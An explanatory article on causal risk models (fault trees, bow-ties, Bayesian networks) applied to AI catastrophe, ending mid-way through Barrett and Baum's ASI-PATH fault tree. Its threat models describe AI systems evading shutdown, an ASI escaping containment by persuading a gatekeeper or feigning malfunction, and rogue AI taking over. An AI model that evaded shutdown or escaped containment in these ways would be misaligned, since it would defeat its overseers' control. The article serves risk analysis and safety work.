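# Causal Models of AI Catastrophe: Fault Trees, Bow-Ties and Bayesian Networks that Separate Direct Failures from Background Conditions

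## Direct failures, background conditions and the diagrams that link them

A causal model of AI catastrophe is a diagram of the ways in which advanced artificial intelligence could cause a disaster, usually with probabilities beside its parts. The approach comes from safety engineering, where analysts have long diagrammed how a reactor could fail or a missile could launch by accident. The top event, at one end of the diagram, is the single unwanted outcome that the analyst sets out to explain. Direct failures, also called proximate hazards, are events that lead to the top event with no further modelled step in between, such as a deployed system evading shutdown. Upstream conditions, which are further back in the diagram, are states of the world that change the probability of direct failures without being failures themselves. They include regulation, security practice and racing, in which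 developers or states speed up AI development, at some cost in safety, because they fear being overtaken.

Whether an event counts as a direct failure depends partly on how detailed the model is. If an analyst adds a step between the evasion of shutdown and the disaster, the evasion becomes an intermediate event. Racing is a background condition at any level of detail, because it isn't required for a disaster and often wouldn't lead to one.

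An example shows how the main kinds of diagram handle this difference. Suppose that a catastrophe happens if and only if a developer deploys a dangerous AI system and its safeguards fail. Suppose also that racing makes both more likely, because hurried developers release sooner and test less. The probabilities are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of the real risk.

### The fault tree

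A fault tree works backwards from the top event through logic gates to the events that could combine to cause it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) describes two basic gates and treats all others as special cases of them. The output event of an AND gate occurs only if all the input events occur, while that of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. The events at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further, are called basic events.

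In the example, "catastrophe" stands above an AND gate with two inputs, "dangerous system deployed" and "safeguards fail". The safeguards are monitoring, which must detect misbehaviour, and a shutdown procedure, which must then stop the system. The safeguards fail if either part fails, so "safeguards fail" stands above an OR gate with the inputs "monitoring misses the misbehaviour" and "shutdown does not work".

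A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is a minimal cut set if it would no longer be enough without any one of its members. The example has two:

- dangerous system deployed, and monitoring misses the misbehaviour;
- dangerous system deployed, and shutdown does not work.

All three basic events together also form a cut set, though not a minimal one. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA's version of the manual, point out that a minimal cut set with only one member marks a weak link, because that single event can cause the top event. The example has no such link, but deployment appears in both minimal cut sets, so preventing it would block both routes to the top event. An analyst can work this out without any probabilities.

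To put numbers on the tree, the simplest assumption is that the basic events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of another. For independent events E₁ to Eₙ the gate formulas are:

AND: P(all occur) = P(E₁) × P(E₂) × … × P(Eₙ)

OR: P(at least one occurs) = 1 − [1 − P(E₁)] × [1 − P(E₂)] × … × [1 − P(Eₙ)]

The OR formula is one minus the probability that none of the events occurs. Suppose a developer deploys a dangerous system with probability 0.3, monitoring misses the misbehaviour with probability 0.25 and shutdown fails with probability 0.2. The safeguards then fail with probability 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the catastrophe has probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

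As a shortcut, analysts often add the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. Here that gives 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.135, which is an eighth too high because it counts twice the case in which monitoring and shutdown both fail. Vesely and colleagues say that the shortcut always errs towards overestimating the risk, by about ten percent or less when the probabilities are below 0.1. It therefore works better for pumps and valves, which rarely fail, than for models of AI catastrophe with large probabilities.

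### The event tree

An event tree instead works forwards from one event, through successive successes and failures, to the possible outcomes. In the example, the starting event is the deployment of a dangerous system. At the first branch, monitoring either detects the misbehaviour (probability 0.75) or misses it (0.25). If monitoring detects it, shutdown either works (0.8) or fails (0.2).

To get the probability of each of the three endings, we multiply the probabilities along its path by the 0.3 probability of deployment. The results are 0.18 for a dangerous system that people notice and stop, 0.045 for one that they notice but cannot stop, and 0.075 for one that they never notice. The probabilities of the two bad endings add up to 0.12, the same as in the fault tree.

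The event tree keeps the endings separate, whereas the fault tree merges both disasters into a single top event. The difference matters because people who have had a warning may be able to limit the damage. The event tree also has an order in time, and each probability in it is conditional on everything earlier along the path, as Stamatelatos and colleagues explain. The 0.2 for shutdown is the chance that it fails once monitoring has raised the alarm, which may differ from the failure rate in a scheduled drill.

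Engineers commonly use the two trees together. The event tree lays out the sequence, and a fault tree supplies the probability at a branch that depends on a complicated system working. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches an event tree for AI that begins with the public release of a model able to write very convincing phishing schemes. The tree branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread failure of the power grid.

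### The bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram puts the top event in the middle of the page, with causes and preventive barriers to its left and consequences and mitigating barriers to its right. A barrier is a measure meant to stop a cause from leading to the top event, or to limit the harm afterwards. In the example, the top event is the catastrophe. A line runs to it from "dangerous system deployed" on the left, and the safeguards are drawn across that line. On the right, lines run from the catastrophe to consequences of different sizes, such as a regional emergency and a worldwide one, with emergency services and reserve infrastructure drawn across them as mitigating barriers.

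A bow-tie shows each protective measure, or barrier, as a separate element that an organisation can attach information to, whereas a fault tree shows only the measure's failure. *BowTie*, a British government news story about military aviation, describes diagrams that list each barrier's owner, its manager, a rating of its effectiveness and the evidence for that rating. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend the bow-tie method to AI developers because it is simple and focuses on controls.

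This simplicity can mislead an analyst who adds numbers to the diagram. Each barrier is usually given a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when it is needed. Suppose this is 0.25 for monitoring and 0.2 for shutdown. Monitoring cannot shut anything down, and a shutdown procedure does nothing unless someone triggers it, so the two form a single barrier that fails if either part fails. Its probability of failure on demand is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4, which makes the probability of catastrophe 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. An analyst who draws them as two barriers on the same line and multiplies their failure probabilities gets 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and so a probability of catastrophe of 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, an eighth of the correct figure. Multiplying would be right if each barrier could stop the danger without the other and their failures were independent.

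A barrier's side of the bow-tie depends on which event the analyst puts at the centre. In Touzet and colleagues' bow-tie, that event is people losing effective control over a powerful AI agent, so international shutdown protocols are on the right, as mitigation. In the running example, the central event is the catastrophe itself, so shutdown is on the left.

### Why racing does not fit under a gate

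Racing has not yet appeared in any of the diagrams. It does not fit in the fault tree, although the obvious places for it would be below "safeguards fail" and "dangerous system deployed", because every line in a fault tree represents a logical relationship. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe the tree as a picture of the events and relationships that are necessary and sufficient for the top event, and racing is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

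Suppose racing has a probability of 0.5, and safeguards fail with probability 0.6 when there is racing and 0.2 when there is none. Putting racing under an AND gate would make it necessary for safeguards to fail, so the 0.2 would have to be 0, even though a slow and careful developer can also have faulty monitoring. Putting it under an OR gate would make racing sufficient for failure, so the 0.6 would have to be 1.

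Another problem with the OR gate is that its inputs, according to Vesely and colleagues, are the output event stated more specifically, not causes of it. For example, "monitoring misses the misbehaviour" is one way for safeguards to fail, whereas racing is a reason they might fail.

The less common INHIBIT gate comes closer. One form of it covers a cause that is "necessary, but not always sufficient", and the analyst writes beside it how often the output follows. This gate can represent the 0.6 but not the 0.2. A modeller can get round this by adding a basic event such as "racing causes the safeguards to fail" to the ordinary failures, but then somebody has to estimate how often racing, rather than something else, caused the failure.

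Racing is also a matter of degree, while events in a fault tree either happen or do not. For related reasons, Koessler and Schuett suspect that fault trees and event trees alone may be too simplistic for catastrophic AI risk, which involves interacting economic, political and social factors as well as failing components. They allow that variations of the two methods could be very useful.

### The Bayesian network

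The links in a Bayesian network can be probabilistic rather than strictly logical. The network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that form no loops. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing into it, and its conditional probability table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

The example needs four variables. Arrows run from racing to deployment and from racing to the failure of safeguards, and from each of these two to catastrophe. Racing has no parents, so its table is the single number 0.5. The tables for its two children are:

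| Racing | Probability that a dangerous system is deployed | Probability that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| No | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The table for catastrophe contains a 1 where a dangerous system is deployed and the safeguards fail, and a 0 in the other three rows, so it is equivalent to the AND gate. Any fault tree made of AND and OR gates can become a Bayesian network in this way, with tables of zeros and ones. Modeling the effect of racing requires values between 0 and 1.

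Write R for racing, D for deployment, S for the failure of safeguards and C for catastrophe, and read the upright bar as "given". The probability of any combination of the four is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(R, D, S, C) = P(R) × P(D | R) × P(S | R) × P(C | D, S)

In general, the joint probability of all the variables in a network is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. The rule follows from the chain rule of probability, which holds for any events whatever:

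P(R, D, S, C) = P(R) × P(D | R) × P(S | R, D) × P(C | R, D, S)

The missing arrows shorten the factorization. No arrow runs from deployment to safeguards, so P(S | R, D) becomes P(S | R). Once the analyst knows whether there is a race, learning of a deployment gives no more information about the safeguards. No arrow runs from racing to catastrophe, so racing drops out of the last factor. A full list of probabilities for four yes-or-no variables requires fifteen independent numbers, while the network requires nine. The AND logic fixes four of those nine, which leaves five to estimate.

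With racing, the probability of catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Without racing, it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The two cases are equally likely, so the total probability is 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.14. Racing makes catastrophe six times as likely because it doubles the chance of deployment and triples the chance that safeguards fail. Averaged over both cases, the direct failures have the same probabilities as in the fault tree, 0.3 and 0.4. The total is higher than their product, 0.12, because racing makes the two failures tend to occur together.

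A network also supports reasoning from effects back to causes. Of the 0.14 probability of catastrophe, 0.12 comes from cases with a race, so an investigator who knew only that the catastrophe had happened should put the probability of a race at 0.12 / 0.14, or about 0.86. A modeller can use the same method to enter new evidence at any node and revise the probabilities at all the others.

Bayesian networks also have drawbacks. Each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows in a variable's table. Loops are not allowed, so one developer's deployment cannot feed back into the same racing node and push other developers to race harder. The arrows are also assumptions, which Touzet and colleagues call strong and difficult to validate. If the hurried developers who deploy dangerous systems also have the worst safeguards, the example is missing an arrow and its figure of 0.14 is wrong.

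### The influence diagram

All the variables in the network above are chance nodes, whose values are random in the model. An influence diagram adds decision nodes, whose values the decision-maker chooses, and usually a measure of how good the outcomes are. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, describe influence diagrams as Bayesian networks with decision nodes added.

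Suppose the model is for a government that could negotiate an agreement to slow AI development. "Agreement" becomes a decision node with an arrow to racing. It has no probability table because the government chooses its value. If the agreement would cut the probability of racing from 0.5 to 0.2, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 0.14 to 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.08. To decide whether to make the agreement, the government has to measure the agreement's drawbacks and the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 units and the agreement itself as a loss of 3, the expected loss is 14 without the agreement and 8 + 3 = 11 with it. The agreement is worth making as long as the loss from the agreement itself is below 6.

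A modeller could get the 0.08 from a plain Bayesian network by changing the probability of racing. The influence diagram also separates what the government can choose from what it can only forecast, and lets the modeller compare the gain with the cost.

A single diagram can also combine these forms. Barrett and Baum use vertical lines without arrows to show lower events combining through gates to cause the event above, and horizontal arrows to show an event or decision that only influences another. In such a diagram, horizontal arrows would connect racing and the agreement to the events they influence.

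### Where the tools come from and who uses them for AI

People wanted to calculate the odds of a disaster before these diagrams existed. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a statistician at General Electric proposed in 1953 to treat an accident at the Hanford plutonium reactors as a chain of small malfunctions, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. Within eight months the company had found that it could not get realistic probabilities, partly because its staff had difficulty imagining all the possible paths to failure.

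The fault tree came from missile work. Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived it in 1962, according to Boeing, which then applied it to the Minuteman missile. The nuclear industry adopted it later in the 1960s, and the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees and event trees to assess whole power plants. Early in NASA's Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of a successful mission. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that this result discouraged the agency from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

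The bow-tie's origin is less certain. The Chemical Engineer's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* traces its earliest mention to hazard analysis course notes from the chemical company ICI, presented at the University of Queensland in 1979. The bow-tie became widely used after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, when Royal Dutch/Shell adopted it as a company standard.

Bayesian networks have a different origin. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised them as a way to reason under uncertainty, and later developed a calculus for predicting the effects of interventions. Doctors, engineers and intelligence analysts have since used Bayesian networks.

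Most of the people who now build such models for AI come from small research organisations. Barrett and Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and Touzet and most of her co-authors at SaferAI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) surveys the more recent work. SaferAI researchers break cyberattacks into steps and estimate how much AI helps at each one. A group at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in Berkeley uses Bayesian networks to judge whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold at which regulators should act. Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted the nuclear industry's methods into a procedure that estimates risk in broad bands instead of exact probabilities.

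Part of the demand for these models comes from regulation. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk modelling by "state of the art" methods, but does not define the term. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which kind of AI risk. The participants leaned towards keeping several models side by side, partly because a model built to test whether a threshold has been crossed may be a poor guide for choosing safeguards.

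## Deciding what counts as the failure and how far back to trace it

The worked example used "catastrophe" without defining it. Someone building a real model has to define the top event first, because the definition determines which causes belong in the diagram and what its probabilities refer to.

### A test for the definition

A definition is clear enough if someone with full knowledge of the world could say whether the event had happened by a given date. Decision analysts call this the clarity test and credit it to Ronald Howard's *Decision Analysis* (1988). Howard imagined a clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and measuring instrument but has no judgment, so a definition fails if applying it takes an opinion about what is "severe" or "meaningful".

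"An AI catastrophe before 2050" is too vague for the clairvoyant to judge. Grey and Segerie (2025) are more specific in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, where they call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10 percent of the world's population. The clairvoyant could check that number, but the definition doesn't specify whether people who lose their jobs count as affected. "At least 10 million people die within one year" is much less ambiguous.

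The analyst also needs a rule for attributing the harm to AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked forecasters about large-scale harm "directly caused by AI". Suppose terrorists release a pathogen after a chatbot gives them advice that is also in textbooks. Under one possible rule, the attack counts only if an official inquiry finds that it would have failed without the AI. The inquiry could be wrong, but the clairvoyant can apply the rule by reading the findings.

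Loss of control is harder to define. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no consensus. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Under that definition, loss of control has already happened many times, so its probability is 1. The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses a far narrower definition, which includes only cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition, but "extremely costly" still needs a figure.

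Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm, but less than the economic damage that US agencies use to identify national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They don't intend the boundaries to be exact, so a modeller who borrows a category still has to add a threshold.

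The definition should also specify who loses control of what. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) illustrates this with the *Titanic*, whose captain lost control of the ship, while many passengers died and could no longer pursue any of their goals. Similarly, a company may lose control of an AI agent that a government can still stop by cutting power to a data centre.

A version that passes the test might read, "Before 1 January 2040, an AI system runs for 30 consecutive days on computers that their owners and the national authorities are trying to shut down." This leaves out a system that nobody tries to shut down because it is so well hidden or so useful. The modeller must either add a second definition for such cases or state that the probability excludes them.

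### Choosing where the harm ends

Even a clear definition can be at the wrong point in the chain of harm. Moving the top event earlier or later changes the list of causes:

| Top event | Typical causes | What leaves the list of causes |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Loss of control, engineered pandemics, failure of every group of survivors | Disasters that people survive |
| Loss of control | Misaligned goals, missed warnings, failed shutdown | Deliberate misuse of an obedient system |
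| Point of no return | The causes of loss of control, plus gradual dependence on AI | Failures of rescue and recovery afterwards |
| State of vulnerability | Use of AI in critical infrastructure, broad permissions | Misalignment and malfunction, which come later |

Extinction passes the clarity test most easily. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. Explaining its causes is harder because the analyst has to show why no group survives, even though people live in scattered places and some depend little on modern infrastructure.

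Sienicki and Sienicki treat irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment as two further outcomes, which may overlap with extinction. Nobody can confirm by a set date that either is permanent, since a collapse that has lasted fifty years could still end. A modeller can replace "permanent" with a fixed period, but the definition will then include some collapses from which people later recover.

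Loss of control is an earlier stopping point, and a bow-tie model from 2026 uses it as its top event. The probability of losing control is not the probability of a disaster, since *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that even a permanent loss of control would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. Choosing this top event also excludes a terrorist attack that uses an AI system doing exactly what its user wants, however many people die. Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH model stops later, at a catastrophe resulting from the actions of a superintelligent AI.

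MTAIR, a project that maps arguments about AI risk as a network, uses points of no return to define the failure. This is practical because prevention has to happen before that point. It also covers slow processes such as "enfeeblement", which Grey and Segerie describe as people delegating so many tasks to AI that society loses the skills and institutions it would need to manage without it. However, a point of no return does not fit the clarity test well. Whether people could still have turned back depends on what would have happened if they had tried, and the clairvoyant knows only what does happen. An analyst can substitute something observable, such as a country's failure in an exercise to run its power grid for a week without AI.

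Stix and colleagues describe an even earlier stage, the "state of vulnerability". AI systems in this state have or could acquire enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once misalignment or an ordinary malfunction triggers it. If this state is the top event, its causes are mostly decisions about where to use AI and what to let it do.

A model can also miss a whole route to the outcome by assuming that a sudden disaster must come first. Write E for any of Sienicki and Sienicki's three outcomes and K for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Then:

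P(E) = P(K) × P(E | K) + P(E and not K)

The last term covers outcomes such as gradual disempowerment in a prosperous world. Suppose the probability of the catastrophe is 0.1, the probability that it leads to one of the three outcomes is 0.2, and the probability of reaching one without it is 0.03. The total is (0.1 × 0.2) + 0.03 = 0.05, and a model that considers only sudden catastrophes omits more than half of it.

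### Items that belong on both sides

Some items, such as value lock-in, can come either before or after the top event. Value lock-in occurs when a set of values becomes so entrenched that nobody can change it. Operators may lose control of an AI system because they can no longer change its goals, or its goals may become entrenched after they lose control for some other reason. Grey and Segerie also apply the term to whole societies, where persuasive and widely used AI could fix today's moral views in place without any system escaping control.

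A modeller who puts "lock-in" on both sides of a bow-tie can count it twice. Suppose loss of control has a probability of 0.10, with 0.04 from cases that begin with lock-in and 0.06 from other cases, half of which lead to lock-in afterwards. The probability that both loss of control and lock-in occur is then 0.04 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.07.

Applying the one-half to every loss of control gives 0.05, which is too low because lock-in has already happened in some of those cases. Adding this 0.05 to the 0.04 on the left gives 0.09, which is too high.

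Safeguards cause a similar problem. Suppose regular reviews let people correct a system's goals but fail half the time. A modeller who draws the reviews on both sides and multiplies will calculate that only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the dangerous cases get through. But in a case that began with lock-in, the reviews have already failed and can't stop it later, so the correct figure is 0.5.

If the same item appears on both sides of a bow-tie, the modeller should split it into two events with different names and a clear order in time. For example, "operators can no longer change the system's goals" can go on the left, and "the system's goals still govern major institutions twenty years later" on the right. If the modeller cannot separate the two, the item should appear only once.

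### Whether racing is a direct cause

A factor can change from "upstream" to "direct" when the top event changes, because these terms describe positions in a particular diagram. In a model of catastrophe, for example, racing is an upstream condition. If the top event is instead the breakdown of a treaty that limits the pace of AI development, a signatory's return to racing is a direct failure.

Published accounts disagree about racing even when they all explain catastrophe. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) name and classify four "proximate causes": malicious use (intentional), an AI race (environmental), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). This scheme resembles the one in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which distinguishes AI that becomes dangerous on purpose, by mistake, through its environment or independently.

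There is a good case for putting racing on the list, because some disasters fit none of the other headings well. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine armies that hand retaliation over to AI systems because each fears its rivals will respond faster. One system mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates, the other side's systems respond, and the war is over before people understand how it began. Nobody planned the war, and no AI had its own goals. The malfunction was an accident, but competition had removed the people who could have contained it. The list is also meant to identify sources of risk that call for intervention, and racing has its own remedies, such as international coordination.

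Racing arguably belongs further back because it usually does its damage through other failures. Grey and Segerie call it a "risk amplifier". It can put powerful models within reach of criminals before security is ready, shorten the time for safety tests, and bring AI into critical infrastructure before society has adapted. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise write that competitive pressure often works through other mechanisms rather than starting a disaster on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves give an example in which racing comes several steps before the harm. A race leads a company to spend less on security, someone leaks its AI system, and a malicious user obtains it.

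The upstream position is better for a diagram with probabilities. In the list of four, "AI race" covers both competitive pressure, which is a condition, and some of the disasters that follow from it. The modeller can make "automated retaliation starts a war" a direct failure and draw arrows from racing to it and to the other direct failures.

Adding the probabilities of the four headings as they stand would inflate the total, because racing can contribute to catastrophes already counted under the other three. Suppose 12 of 100 possible futures end in catastrophe, 4 through malicious use, 3 through accidents and 5 through rogue AIs, and that racing contributed to 8 of the 12. Experts who give a probability for each heading may answer 4, 3, 5 and 8 percent, which adds up to 20 percent instead of the true 12.

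Even after fixing the top event, the analyst has some choice about where to place other factors in the causal chain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six risks from a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, through an event to a consequence. The six are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Where possible, Chin treats the AI's capabilities as the hazard, partly because developers already test for them, but accepts that the choice is somewhat subjective. In the biological weapons pathway, the hazard is a capable model and the malicious user comes in later, though a police force might reasonably start with the user.

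In Chin's geopolitical pathway, an AI race raises tensions, the hazard is an unstable international environment, and almost any event could set off a war. Wars can start this way, but an analyst would have to specify the event further before giving it a probability.

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions: intent, competence, whether humans or AI are responsible, the number of agents involved, linearity, whether outsiders bear the harm, and whether the harm is direct or secondary. Linearity is the most useful for choosing a diagram. Chin suggests traditional risk techniques for linear pathways, such as the one for biological weapons. For pathways with feedback and cascading effects, including gradual loss of control, Chin suggests methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how the parts of a system interact.

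### How far back to go

Grey and Segerie mention winner-take-all rewards, investor pressure and underdeveloped liability law among the causes of racing. They contrast AI with the drug industry, where competition is also intense but companies rarely race to cut safety, because regulators must approve their products and lawsuits can be ruinous. An analyst could go on to ask why AI lacks such rules, then why governments fear falling behind each other, and never reach a natural starting point.

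A workable rule is to trace each branch back to something the decision-maker can change, and to go further only to include a common cause, a condition that makes several failures more likely at once. The analyst should stop wherever the evidence runs out. Stix and colleagues similarly focus on where people deploy AI systems and what they allow those systems to do, because researchers understand too little about how a system's capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control.

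The theft of model weights is a good test of the rule. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring. If the top event is an attack in which people using an AI model kill at least 10 million others within a year, theft is one way for the attackers to get a suitable model. Weak security makes theft easier, and the developer can improve it, so a developer's causal model could stop there.

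The exception for common causes extends the model one step further back, to racing, which both weakens security and shortens the tests that would show whether the AI can help make weapons. Racing is a chance node because a single developer has little power over it. The rivalry between states that drives the race can be left out, since the developer cannot change it and would struggle to find evidence for its effect.

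A government would treat racing differently if it could negotiate the agreement from the earlier example, which cuts the probability of a race from 0.5 to 0.2. If the probability of theft is 0.16 with a race and 0.04 without one, the agreement would reduce the overall probability of theft from 0.10 to 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.064. A model that began with theft at a fixed 0.10 would show no benefit from the agreement, because that figure is based on an even chance of a race.

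## Drawing a fault tree: the ASI-PATH model of superintelligence catastrophe

Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH model uses a fault tree to analyze catastrophes caused by an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They took its structure from the literature of the time, especially the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

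The model follows one broad scenario in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. It creates a more intelligent AI, which creates another, and this "takeoff" continues until the result is an ASI. The ASI gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world completely, and uses it in a way that causes a global catastrophe.

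Barrett and Baum assume that an ASI having this advantage isn't in itself a catastrophe, though they accept that this assumption can be disputed. An analyst who rejects it would need only the half of the tree that explains how the ASI gains the advantage.

### Six conditions that must all hold

An AND gate below the top event joins two conditions: an ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage, and its actions are unsafe. Each of them has its own AND gate with three inputs:

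| An ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage | The ASI's actions are unsafe |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through takeoff is possible | Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail |
| People create a seed AI | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely |

Experts dispute several of the six. Some doubt that people could ever build an AI with human-level intelligence, or that such an AI could build a smarter one. Some expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to become cooperative without human help. But the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that almost any simple goal could be unsafe, because an AI whose only goal is to play good chess might hoard the world's resources to play better. Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an ASI that already had a decisive strategic advantage.

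Because all these gates are ANDs, making any one of the six conditions false would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Some conditions are better places to intervene than others, though, since nobody can change whether superintelligence is possible, and if Bostrom is right, deterrence is hopeless.

### Creating a seed AI and failing to contain it

Barrett and Baum add more detail below three of the six conditions. Under the creation of a seed AI, they draw two main branches and a catch-all for anything else. One main branch is AI of novel design, which has four routes:

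- artificial general intelligence, with roughly human-level ability or better in all respects;
- a "self-improvement specialist", which is worse than humans at most things but talented at coding and AI research;
- neuromorphic AI, which copies part of the human brain's design;
- any other novel design.

The other main branch is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of an entire human brain. It requires people to scan a brain in enough detail, translate the scan into a digital representation and run the simulation.

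The catch-all nodes keep the logic complete, since an OR gate has to include every way its output could occur. They are harder to use once the tree includes probabilities, because someone must then estimate the likelihood of a route that nobody has described.

Containment means anything that stops an AI from becoming an ASI with a decisive strategic advantage. This includes limits on takeoff. A takeoff could be "hard" (too fast for people to intervene) or "soft" (slow enough for them to do so), and either kind could come from more hardware, faster hardware or smarter software. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) explains the fast versions. In a hardware overhang, powerful computers exist before anyone knows how to use them for general intelligence, so a new algorithm could suddenly run on thousands or millions of machines. In a speed explosion, AIs design faster hardware, which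 lets them design the next generation in less time. In an intelligence explosion, each AI designs a smarter one. The three could also reinforce each other, so an analyst should not simply add their probabilities.

The other part of containment applies to an ASI that already exists. It fails if the developers don't try to contain the ASI, or if the ASI escapes, for example by persuading a human gatekeeper or pretending to malfunction.

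It is unclear whether the two parts are joined by OR or AND. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* if superintelligence containment fails, but then restate this as a seed AI taking off *and* people failing to contain the resulting ASI. The restatement fits their definitions better, since an ASI that stays confined has no decisive strategic advantage. If each part fails independently with probability 0.5, containment fails with probability 0.75 under OR and 0.25 under AND.

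### How attempts at safe goals fail

Barrett and Baum describe two main approaches to making an AI's goals safe. In one, developers prove mathematically before launch that their safety measures are correct, for instance that the goals will not change as the AI improves itself. In the other, which works only if takeoff is slow, people train the AI with rewards and punishments during takeoff, somewhat as parents raise a child. A catch-all category covers any other approach.

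Each approach can fail in five ways, and any one of them is enough:

- **No attempt:** the developers never try the approach.
- **Theory failure:** the idea itself is wrong, for example because the developers choose a goal that turns out to be unsafe.
- **Implementation failure:** a coding error or hardware fault spoils a sound idea.
- **Adversary failure:** somebody interferes, such as a rogue team member, a competing developer, a misguided governing body or another AI.
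- **Other failure:** anything else.

Each failure can occur before or during takeoff, so three approaches with five types of failure each give 30 events at the bottom of this branch. "No attempt" makes sense as a failure only if an AND gate joins the three approaches, because developers who never try a mathematical proof might still succeed through training.

The list helps an analyst match failures to remedies. Better security could keep out a rogue employee, for example, but it would not correct a mistaken theory.

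### Interventions and the missing race

The diagram includes five interventions as decision nodes, with arrows to events at the bottom of the tree. Review boards, which could stop or redirect risky research, influence each type of seed AI project and the chance that developers create an ASI without containment. Encouraging safety research influences all 30 goal-safety failures. Enhancing human abilities, perhaps with brain-computer interfaces, could help people keep up with a soft takeoff. Confinement and enforcement influence whether an ASI escapes. Confinement restricts an AI through its own hardware or software, while enforcement relies on other AIs to hold it back.

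Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from an intervention to each low-level event because the intervention may work better on some events than on others. A review board might easily find a large neuromorphic project but have little influence over an AI that emerged from networks already in use. Suppose each route has an independent probability of 0.2. The chance of at least one seed AI is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. A board that halves only the neuromorphic risk reduces the total to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. A modeller who drew one arrow to the top of the branch and halved the total would get 0.18.

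ASI-PATH has no node for racing. Barrett and Baum mention racing in the text as a possible reason for launching a seed AI early, and they include a competing team among the possible adversaries. In a companion chapter (Barrett and Baum 2017, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management*), they list an arms race as a potentially important factor but again leave it out of the fault tree. They also write that the risk has "the dynamics of a race", meaning that society must develop safety measures before it develops ASI.

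The omission matters because an early launch could lower some risks in the tree and raise others. The hardware would be less advanced, which might make takeoff slower and easier to contain, but developers would have less time to design safe goals. With no node for racing or the launch date, the diagram cannot represent this trade-off.

### When the logic itself is uncertain

Barrett and Baum also draw a second version of the goal-safety branch, organised by specific measures instead of types of failure. Developers could build four kinds of measure into a seed AI before launch: goals that will be safe once it is superintelligent, goals that stay stable as it improves itself, openness to training during takeoff, and anything else that helps. They could take further measures during takeoff.

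Barrett and Baum label the gates "AND/OR?" because it is not clear how many of these measures safety requires. The labels are easy to misread because the inputs are failures. With an AND gate, the AI is unsafe only if all the measures fail, so any one of them is enough for safety. With an OR gate, a single failure makes the AI unsafe, so safety requires all of them.

Suppose that each of the four measures before launch fails independently with probability 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration. The probability that the attempt to make the AI safe before launch fails is then:

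AND: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25 percent

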